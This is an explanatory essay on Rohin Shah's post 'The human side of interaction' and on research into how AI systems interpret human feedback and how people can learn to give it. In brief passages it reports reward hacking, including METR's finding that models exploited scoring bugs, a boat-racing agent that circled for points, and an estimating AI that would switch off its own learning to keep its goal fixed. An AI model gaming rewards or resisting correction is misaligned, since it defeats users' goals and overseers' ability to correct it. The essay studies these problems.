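# Rohin Shah's "The human side of interaction": how people and AI systems adapt to each other through feedback

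## What the post says and where it comes from

"The human side of interaction" is a short essay on AI safety that Rohin Shah published on January 24, 2019, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. It is about feedback, meaning anything a person gives an AI system to show what they want, such as a score, an example, a choice between two options, or a correction. Shah claims that the AI system has to assume something about what the feedback means, and that the person should give feedback that the system will interpret correctly. The post belongs to a longer series, *Value Learning*, and both claims address problems that earlier posts had left open.

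Shah was then in the fifth year of a PhD at UC Berkeley, where he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview from the month before. He also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research in the field. He now heads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, as Robert Wiblin notes in introducing a more recent interview with him. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.)

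### Learning values instead of writing them down

In value learning, an AI system uses data about people to infer what they want, so nobody has to write its goal by hand. The reference entry *Value learning* traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey objected to plain reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as it can, because the reward may not match what the designers cared about. He proposed giving the system a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Each candidate has a probability, which the system revises as it interacts with the world, and the system judges an action by its average value across the pool.

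Shah divides value learning into an ambitious and a narrow form. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he describes the ambitious form as learning one explicit utility function from human behaviour, good enough that a very capable system could maximise it and make the world better than people could on their own. He assumes the learner has unlimited computing power and data, and can even place a person in any simulated world, with fake memories of their life so far, to see what they do. Even so, he treats the result only as a definition of good behaviour, which leaves the further problem of building a system that behaves that way.

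Narrow value learning has a more modest aim, which Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to unfamiliar circumstances. The domain might be as small as one person's taste in food or as large as their life goals. The simplest version is imitation, which limits the system to the skill of the person it copies. A system that learns from people's preferences between behaviours can do better, since people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. A reader pointed out that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had defined narrow value learning differently, as learning people's instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. Shah replied that he had deliberately given the term a second meaning because he thought both definitions referred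 to the same thing.

### From the AI system to the human-AI system

The *Value Learning* sequence has three parts, on ambitious value learning, goals versus utility functions, and narrow value learning. The first part came out in November 2018 and consists largely of other people's essays, which Shah collected and put in order. Its conclusions about ambitious value learning are mostly negative.

One reason is that behaviour does not reveal values by itself. Shah gave an example in the Future of Life Institute interview. If he picks an apple over an orange, an observer could equally conclude that he likes apples and is good at getting what he likes, or that he likes oranges and has a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants. To choose between these explanations, a learner needs some prior assumption about how people's choices relate to their wants.

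The other reason concerns situations nobody has faced yet. Suppose people could copy themselves as software. A commitment to equal votes, applied literally, would let one person decide every election by making millions of copies. Shah thought that today's values, taken at face value, probably do imply this, and that people have not thought it through. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* went further, arguing that someone who lives through different experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the simulated worlds would not yield one consistent utility function. Shah conceded much of this and replied that, if it is right, this scheme and every other one in which an AI maximises expected utility are in trouble.

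Part two covers why people thought a single utility function was necessary. The standard argument is roughly that people could not exploit an AI much smarter than they are, and that an agent nobody can exploit must act as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The utility function would then be the only part of such a system that its designers can influence, and even a slightly wrong one may lead to catastrophe. Shah objects that the premise about unexploitable agents rules nothing out, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. He argues that if future AI systems do pursue fixed long-term goals, it will be because people chose to build them that way, and people could choose another design. He had already sketched one in *Alignment Newsletter 38*, at Christmas 2018. Under that design, only the person and the AI system together need to have a goal, and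 the AI should change over time along with the people it serves.

The later posts call this combination the human-AI system, meaning the person and the AI system analysed as one thing, joined by the feedback between them. Part three is about how such a system could work. "Human-AI Interaction", of January 15, 2019, argues that to act well over a long period, an AI needs a continuing supply of information about what people want, much as a self-driving car needs sensors. In the obvious design, the AI keeps a running estimate of the person's reward function (a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the system tries to maximize over time) and acts on the current estimate. The flaw in this design is that switching off the learning process is a good action according to the current estimate, because it stops anyone from changing the goal.

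The next post, "Reward uncertainty", offers a partial repair. The system holds many possible reward functions at once, with a probability for each, and plans on the understanding that it will learn more. Further feedback then helps it towards its goal, so it has a reason to keep the learning process running. Shah was frank about what the repair leaves untouched. In the newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* he wrote that the design still takes for granted that the person knows their own true reward function, and that it still requires an assumption about the meaning of the person's feedback. "The human side of interaction" takes up the second of these. (The contents page puts it directly after "Reward uncertainty", although "Following human norms", the post listed after it, had gone up four days earlier.)

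### The argument, step by step

Shah begins by noting that his last few posts focused on the AI system, and asks what there is to say about the human. His answer has six steps.

1. Feedback has no fixed meaning. A reward function, a demonstration or a choice between two behaviours is a piece of data, and the same data can come from people who want different things.
2. An AI system that learns from feedback therefore needs an assumption that leads from what the person did or said to what the person wants. Shah's word for this is "semantics".
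3. If the assumption is wrong, the system will behave wrongly, even when the person was sincere and careful.
4. Designers can choose a better assumption. Under inverse reward design, for instance, the system trusts a reward function only as a guide to the situations its author had in mind.
5. The person's behaviour is adjustable too. Shah calls the way a person produces feedback in each situation the human policy, and suggests that overseers could learn to give feedback in the form the system expects.
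6. A mismatch between what the person means and what the system infers can thus be repaired from either end, or from both.

The paperclip story illustrates the third step. In its popular form, people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it makes them at the expense of everything else. Shah suspects that this was not the story's original point, but he uses this version because it is widely known. In his analysis, the reward function was a piece of feedback, but the AI treated it as a complete description of the best behaviour in every possible environment. No designer has considered every possible environment, so no reward function should be interpreted that way. Shah (2019) summarised the post five days later in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, where he wrote that AI researchers nonetheless implicitly interpret reward functions this way.

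Shah attributes the failure in the story to the designer and the system together, whereas the usual moral is that people must specify goals with extreme care. The designer wrote something that would have been a sensible hint to a colleague, and the system treated it as a final instruction. Changing either how the designer writes or how the system interprets it could fix this, and the story doesn't show which would be easier.

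The second step needs a qualification, because some proposals contain no dedicated rule for interpreting feedback. Shah omits this from the closing summary, where he writes that the AI "must" make an assumption, but the post discusses two such proposals. In iterated amplification, a person works through hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and a new system learns to reproduce the result. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both methods are meant to learn how people reason, and people already know how to interpret one another, so the systems may learn the human way of interpreting feedback without anyone having to write it down. Shah first writes that such methods "may not" face the problem of interpretation, and then states that iterated amplification and debate do not have it. Such a system still relies on an assumption, but the assumption is part of what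 the system has learned, so a designer would have more trouble inspecting it. People's conduct also still matters, because a debate judge who rewards the more entertaining speaker over the one who gave the most true and useful information will train the debaters to entertain.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. A learner's need for some assumption is close to a matter of logic, as the example of the apple and the orange shows. But the post offers no experiment to support its empirical claim that people can learn to give feedback in a more useful form. Shah words this claim tentatively ("we could imagine", "we might hope") and adds that the best way to give feedback depends strongly on the learning method.

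### Which claim belongs to which post

Throughout the post, Shah treats the person as having something to convey to the AI system, and the difficulty lies in conveying it. He does not argue that people's preferences change while they interact with the system. When he writes about training overseers, he means changing how they express and weigh what they want. For example, he would like them to think harder about consequences and to keep options open. He does not suggest that this training will change their values.

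The claim about changing values comes from "Human-AI Interaction", where Shah compares the evolution of human values in response to new environments and technologies to gusts of wind that push a vehicle off course, and concludes that the system needs fresh information to stay on track. Even there, Shah attributes the change mainly to the world at large. He only briefly raises the possibility that the AI itself could change people's values, remarking that people do not fully know their own goals and that manipulation is therefore a concern. The entry on *Value learning* states more directly that human values are somewhat mutable and that an AGI could affect them.

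In a third post, "Future directions for narrow value learning", Shah writes that most work so far has gone into making AI systems understand people better, and that having humans "adapt to AI systems" would probably help too. He lists this as a topic for research and reports no results.

Together, the three posts describe a cycle in which a person and an AI system adapt to each other, though no single post covers all of it. The person wants something and expresses it through feedback, which they have partly learned how to give. The system interprets the feedback using its assumption about how feedback relates to what the person wants, then acts. Circumstances change, perhaps because of what the system did, and the person wants something slightly different. The system then needs new feedback and may need a new way to interpret it.

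### Reception

The post attracted little attention. It has 19 points, the forum's measure of readers' votes, in the list of linked posts beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, compared with 34 for "Human-AI Interaction" and 51 for the conclusion to the sequence. It drew two comments, neither about feedback. One reader wondered why anybody believes that human values are good, and proposed simulating history from a starting point such as 1945 or the early Roman Empire, with actors who hold different values, to see whether things turn out better. The reply was that human values are by definition the standard by which people call anything good, and that the first reader seemed to be worried about human behaviour.

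Discussion elsewhere focused on the whole sequence or its opening. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, Garriga Alonso (2019) announced a Cambridge reading group session for February 13, three weeks after the post appeared, but the assigned reading was the introduction and part one. In May, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019) reported that Shah had taken questions on value learning at the AI Safety Reading Group.

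The sequence itself made more use of the post's ideas. In its conclusion, published on February 3, 2019, Shah turns the point about interpretation into a test for any proposed solution to alignment, which is to ask what the AI system assumes about the feedback it gets. He also keeps the idea of the human policy, writing that designers who are no longer limited to choosing a utility function have "another source of influence", because they can train the people who supervise the system, much as companies train the operators of other computer systems.

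## How an AI system decides what feedback means

The AI system in the paperclip story takes a reward function too literally. To avoid this, a system needs a different assumption about how the author came to write it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already worked out such an assumption in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), and Shah uses it as his main example.

### Inverse reward design

Suppose an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on lawns and paths until the robot behaves well. She never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the function may drive into any lava it encounters. Because her tests included no lava, a function with a heavy penalty for it would have produced the same behaviour in all of them. Her choice of function is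 therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function Alice writes the proxy, and the function that captures what she wants the true reward. They assume that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

The number β represents the designer's skill. At zero, she picks proxies at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. The AI system knows the proxy and has to infer the true reward from it. For each candidate true reward, it calculates how likely a designer with that aim would have been to write this proxy, then multiplies that probability by the candidate's prior probability.

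People do something similar with language. "Some of the apples are red" usually conveys that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, and inverse reward design applies it to reward functions.

Shah gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI system learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Suppose that on the training course, maximising the score also wins the race, and that the system considers two candidates for the true reward, "score" and "win". The training behaviour earns 10 under either candidate (the numbers here are invented). If the two have equal priors and equal normalising constants (the totals that make the probabilities add up to one), each has a probability of 0.5. With β at 1, a third candidate under which the same behaviour earned only 7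 would be about 20 times less likely than either.

Now the boat moves to a new course, where it can circle for points.

| Action | Value by "score" | Value by "win" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Finishing | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

A system that maximises the average of the candidate reward functions still circles. Its uncertainty makes no difference, because averaging the functions amounts to maximising a single blended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning, which chooses the action whose lowest value under any candidate is highest. Here, that action is finishing. Shah notes that the system could also ask people for more feedback once it detects that the two candidates conflict.

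Worst-case planning depends on where zero falls on each scale. If we add 15 to both values in the "win" column, finishing still beats circling by 10 on that scale, and the average still favours circling by one point. But the worst case for circling is now 15, against 8 for finishing, so the cautious planner circles too. To prevent this, the system has to measure every candidate against a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the typical behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Caution can also make a robot miss opportunities, since one that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

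They tested the method in simulated grids where the training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, but about 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no label for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The robot that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that fitted behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and also work out how uncertain those weights were. No human designers took part, so the experiments show that the inference works when the assumption about designers is roughly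 true, but not how well that assumption fits real designers. The method also requires the system to know which environment the designer had in mind and to have something close to the true reward among its candidates.

### Treating human error as noise

Most feedback comes as demonstrations or choices, and the usual assumption is that the people giving it are Boltzmann rational. The probability that a person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the option's value), which has the same form as the formula above. With β at 1, someone choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth one point more, and 95% if it is worth three points more. Under this model, people can make any mistake, but mistakes are random and large ones are rare.

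Shah defended Boltzmann rationality in a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. He said that a usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that Boltzmann rationality is a sensible way to do both. The model handles systematic errors poorly. If someone keeps eating cake although on reflection they would rather protect their health, random mistakes are a poor explanation, because they would not all go in the same direction. The system will therefore tend to conclude that the person wants whatever the cake leads to.

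One remedy is to learn people's biases from data as well. Shah had tried this with Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in a 2019 paper, and he described the results to Filan. They simulated people with several biases, including overconfidence, short-sightedness and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and trained a neural network to infer both the bias and the reward function. With no further assumptions, the inferred reward functions were useless, and acting on them earned about zero reward on average. The results improved when the researchers started the network from the assumption that people are nearly optimal, or gave it the true reward functions for half of the tasks. Even then, learning the biases worked only slightly better than using the Boltzmann model, and only because the researchers ran the Boltzmann model through the same error-prone network.

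### What a single comparison can mean

Boltzmann rationality doesn't specify which quantity people have in mind when they choose. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Typically, a person sees two short segments of behaviour and clicks on the better one. A preference model then turns the click into evidence about the person's reward function.

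The most common preference model uses *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, a segment's regret is the best total available at its start, minus the reward collected during it, minus the best total still available at its end. Both models feed a difference into the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability:

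- Partial return: P(A over B) = logistic(return of A − return of B)
- Regret: P(A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

The two can disagree sharply. In an example from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the goal is 10 moves away. In segment A, the vehicle spends three moves going away from the goal and picks up two coins. In segment B, it spends three moves heading straight for the goal.

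The partial return of A is −3 + 2 = −1, and B's is −3. The difference is 2, so this model predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.88.

In the regret model, the best possible total at the start is 50 − 10 = 40. After segment A the goal is 13 moves away, so the best remaining total is 37 and A's regret is 40 − (−1) − 37 = 4. After segment B the goal is seven moves away, so the best remaining total is 43 and B's regret is 40 − (−3) − 43 = 0. The model predicts that people will choose B with probability 0.98.

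Suppose the person clicks on B. Both segments contain three moves, and the only thing A adds is two coins. A system that assumes partial return can explain the click only by concluding that coins are bad or that the person slipped, so it lowers the value it assigns to coins. A system that assumes regret can leave that value at +1, because it expects someone who likes coins to choose B when the coins aren't worth the detour.

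Knox and colleagues argue that people judge more by regret than by partial return. They compare a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash but gets scraped. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has been penalised so far. Regret better predicted the preferences they collected from people on a grid-based driving task, and it led to better-behaved systems. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, which partial return does not guarantee. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which is doubtful for beginners.

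If partial return describes people badly, we need to explain why assuming it works in practice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when people judge by regret but the system assumes partial return. The system then learns a score for how much worse each action is than the best one available, and treats this score as a reward. Maximising it still produces the right behaviour as long as the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. In practice, the learned scores for the best actions are slightly off. If the scores in some loop of actions add up to more than zero, maximising them favours repeating the loop for ever, and if every loop adds up to less than zero, it favours ending the task early. The mistake changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this bias correctly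 predicted the direction of the change in 73 of them.

### Can a wrong assumption be good enough?

A standard objection to ambitious value learning is that every assumption about human behaviour is wrong somewhere, so no system can infer a person's one true utility function. Shah accepts much of this but replies that a flawed assumption might still let a system learn some values, at least as well as people learn one another's. That depends on how errors in the assumption lead to errors in what the system infers.

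Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the most general treatment in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can differ only slightly from the model and still lead the system to infer a badly wrong reward function. The proof relies on placing the deviations at exactly the actions the system observes. Under a further condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person, so a better model lowers the limit on the error. The condition is roughly that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Most of the simulated biases they tried satisfied it, and real people's play in a lunar-landing game gave similarly encouraging results, but they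 also found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. The guarantee covers only the reward function, and a small error there can still cause very bad behaviour in some environments.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones, and a watching robot infers that they like paying more for less. In simulations, some errors of this kind mattered much more than others, and some cancelled out on average. The worst cases arose when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also missed options the person did have. The robot could then interpret the person's feedback as the worst possible choice and learn the opposite of what they wanted.

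*Human irrationality* (2021) similarly reports that a person's biases sometimes help a system that knows about them, while wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality does far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a large one further off. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the large reward is not worth much.

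The case closest to Shah's argument is a person who adapts to the system. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who just does the task, from a pedagogic one, who does it in a way meant to teach. Suppose a robot knows that walking on pavement is allowed and thinks it equally likely that walking on grass is allowed or forbidden. If both are allowed, a literal person takes each path half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone take the pavement, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and to certainty if it assumes the person is pedagogic. That certainty is unfounded if the person is actually literal.

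Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff. A literal robot with a pedagogic person then does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one cannot help. If the person starts teaching the literal robot, the result can only improve.

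They then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids with coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Some participants were paid only for their own score, and others also for the score of a learner who would watch them. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did badly with literal people. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those trying to teach. Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better did not help. The robot needs to distinguish one goal from another, and a model can be poor at that even if it is good at predicting what people do given their goal.

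Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue for richer models of people that vary with the person, the context and the course of the interaction. People surely do vary in these ways, but the results of Milli and Dragan suggest that a more realistic model can make a system more fragile. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found an extreme version of this danger. When a person uses actions purely as signals to a robot, the pair can learn as fast as possible, but they can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the person encoded them. These findings are compatible with Shah's hope of a good-enough assumption, but that assumption need not be the most realistic one.

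### Meaning learned from human language

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they now offer a test of Shah's idea that some systems can learn to interpret feedback as humans do without an explicit rule.

It has held up well in one respect, because developers can state what they want in ordinary language and expect the model to look for the intention behind it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic also wants Claude to recognise that the deeper intention behind its more specific guidelines is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. That instruction would be useless to a system that takes instructions literally, like the one in the paperclip story. Still, Anthropic cautions that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not match the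 description.

An AI system can understand what users want and still not do it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them. METR concludes that the models understood the users but were misaligned with the users' goals. Misinterpretation, Shah's diagnosis of the paperclip story, does not explain these cases.

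The explanation may lie in the training, which still relies on an explicit assumption about feedback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical RLHF process, in which people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The fitting step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options. This fixed formula determines how people's choices affect the reward model, however subtly the language model understands people. Later training then treats the learned score as a literal objective, as the system in the paperclip story does with its own. It also pushes the language model towards new kinds of responses, on which the reward model's scores are less reliable.

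Research from 2025 and 2026 describes what can go wrong:

- Reward models can latch on to length, tone or flattery because these went along with people's choices in the training data, according to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025).
- A reward model can look accurate in training and still lower the share of responses that people would accept after release. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a simple mathematical example.
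- Many RLHF methods are highly sensitive to errors in the preference model, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out. Their alternative still converges on the right answer when the preference model is wrong, provided that it has a correct estimate of the policy that produced the responses.

The choice between partial return and regret, however, makes little difference in RLHF for language models, which usually treats a whole response as a single step and trains the model to give the response with the highest score. Knox and colleagues show that in this setting the procedure is the same whether the score represents reward or negative regret. The choice does matter when a system learns from long conversations or tasks with many steps, where a response can be worth giving for what it makes possible later. For such tasks, Hatgis-Kessell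 and colleagues have tried training people to judge in the way the preference model assumes.

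## How people give feedback, and whether they can be trained to do it better

Shah hopes overseers can learn to give more useful feedback, and he points out that AI researchers already learn to write reward functions that produce the right behaviour. What overseers would have to learn depends on how the system interprets their feedback.

Under inverse reward design, the designer has to test a reward function thoroughly in the training environment and make sure it produces near-optimal behaviour there, but need not worry much about other environments. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, needs near-optimal demonstrations. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the system share a goal and the person can demonstrate in order to teach, so Shah expects the best way to give feedback to be very different. Someone who had learned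 to supervise one kind of system might therefore supervise another badly. A debate judge needs only the discipline to keep judging by truth and usefulness, not technical habits like these.

Shah wants overseers to be cautious and keep their options open so that the AI system learns to do the same, and he hopes they can relax once it has. Whether the system learns caution depends on its assumptions. For example, if an overseer prefers a slow route because the robot could still turn back on it, a system that considers only speed and scenery may conclude that the overseer prefers the route for its scenery.

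Shah compares this to human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to make computers easier to use. People first controlled machines by programming them directly, then by writing reward functions, and now increasingly by comparing, ranking and demonstrating behaviour. In this view, if the system misinterprets people's answers to a question, the question is a badly designed control. Designers can change the question or teach people how to answer it.

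### Teaching people the system's formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both. Participants compared short routes that a delivery van took on a grid. The scoring matched the earlier example with the coins, except that some roads took away 2 points per move and hitting a sheep took away 50. The researchers taught every participant these values, so they knew the true reward function and could compare it with what a system learned from the choices alone. They then tried to bring people's choices closer to one of two preference models, partial return (the points collected along the route) or regret (how far the route falls short of the best possible play).

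They tested three interventions:

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each route's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while 42 people saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn.
- **Training.** Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned regret. They practised on 18 comparisons, 12 of them with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs of routes on a different map. Ten others had no such training.
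- **Rewording the question.** Nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points towards partial return. Nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points towards regret, and nine answered the neutral "Which path do you prefer?"

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers had steered towards that model. It also includes a follow-up in which people trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game.

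| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the number and training them in the same game each worked for both models (p < 0.01). So people can learn to give feedback in the form a system expects, as Shah suggested, at least in a simple game. The trained groups also answered a question (for example, which path had the highest score so far) that named the quantity they had learned, so their results combine the effects of training and wording.

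In every control group, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Training in partial return therefore teaches people to ignore where a route leads, which they would normally consider. The participants noticed this, and those trained in partial return reported agreeing with their rule less often than those trained in regret did with theirs (an average of 4.2 versus 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7).

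Closer conformity to a formula did not always help the system. When people trained in regret, the system more often learned a reward function that led to nearly optimal driving. When they trained in partial return, the learned reward functions did comparatively poorly, although people had followed the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the routes chosen for comparison. In most comparisons, both routes lasted three moves. If the system's value for each move is 2 points too high, both totals rise by 6 and the difference between them stays the same, so the system cannot tell from people's choices whether a move loses a point or earns one. A van that earns points by moving can score more by never arriving. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the destination early.

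In the spaceship game, conformity rose only for partial return. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and less skill at working out their number (4.6 against 6.0), even though they agreed with their rule more. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already followed regret fairly closely. The learned reward functions improved for both models, even though people's choices had barely changed for regret. The researchers judged these improvements from graphs instead of testing them statistically, and with ten people in each group, some of the differences may be due to chance.

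Rewording the question takes much less time than training people, which made sessions about twice as long. Rewording had a small effect on choices, statistically significant only for partial return (p < 0.05), though the learned reward functions improved for both models. A further test added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. A good decision could then have bad luck, so judging a decision differed from judging its expected outcome. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about outcomes. Their answers moved significantly towards regret, but not towards the outcome-based model. Designers who reword a question need to test how the new wording affects people's answers.

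Someone who has learned a formula may give answers that fit it better without revealing more about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they do not try to change people's reward functions, only how people use them to make choices. This was true in their experiments almost by design, because the researchers supplied the points. No such points exist for a good conversation or a well-run hospital. To say which of two conversations had the higher "score so far", people would first have to decide what to count. The training might influence that decision, but the experiments do not test whether it does.

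### Feedback depends on the learner

A person's feedback also depends on what they think of the system they are teaching. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. People rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In its first two attempts, it behaved badly for some people, passably for others and well for the rest. In the third, it behaved passably for everyone, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour.

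People therefore judged the same first step in the third attempt, but had seen different dogs before it. Those who had seen a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8. The last two averages did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the first.

Shah cites this work as showing that people who are asked for a reward signal provide a critique of current behaviour instead. MacGlashan and colleagues express the idea with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the value of what the learner usually does:

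advantage = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the passable one 6 and the good one 10 (these numbers are invented). The passable route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route, −4 for a dog that always takes the good route, and zero for a dog that already takes the passable route. People punished that last dog instead of giving it a neutral score, so the formula fits their feedback imperfectly. They may have been losing patience because the dog did not improve.

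A system that treats such feedback as a reward to maximise can learn the wrong behaviour. A dog praised for every improvement could keep leaving the path and returning to it for more praise, and earlier research had found that learners do fall into such loops. Systems that treat feedback as a fixed score for each action have a different problem. Trainers tend to praise an action less once the learner has mastered it, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned a behaviour as a result.

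Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. COACH fixes the mismatch by changing the system, and it lets trainers keep useful techniques, such as praising a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticising it later.

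COACH also makes an assumption about how people give feedback, which a trainer may not share. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Ishaan Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform below its best with feedback given as rewards, advantages or judgments of which action is right. They proved that a modified version converges with all three. People have less to learn when a system can handle several styles of feedback, which is valuable if training tires them.

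### What people believe the system can do

MacGlashan and colleagues showed people how the learner behaved. In practice, people often have to guess this, and may have to guess how it will behave after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a person who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer it. If the trained car still makes mistakes, that person's feedback has taught it to take a road where mistakes are fatal.

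The regret model assumes that people judge actions as if perfect play will follow. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect play with whatever behaviour the person expects from the system. They define the ideal belief as the one whose resulting feedback produces the best system that could come out of training on the given comparisons. If the person's estimate of an action's value differs from this ideal by δ, then

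performance after training ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later compared with a reward now. With γ at 0.9, an error of 2 points can lead to a loss of at most 20 points, and with γ at 0.99 the loss can reach 200. The proof assumes that people apply their beliefs without mistakes, that each comparison covers a single action and that the trained system obeys every preference. The proof limits the worst-case loss but does not predict the usual loss.

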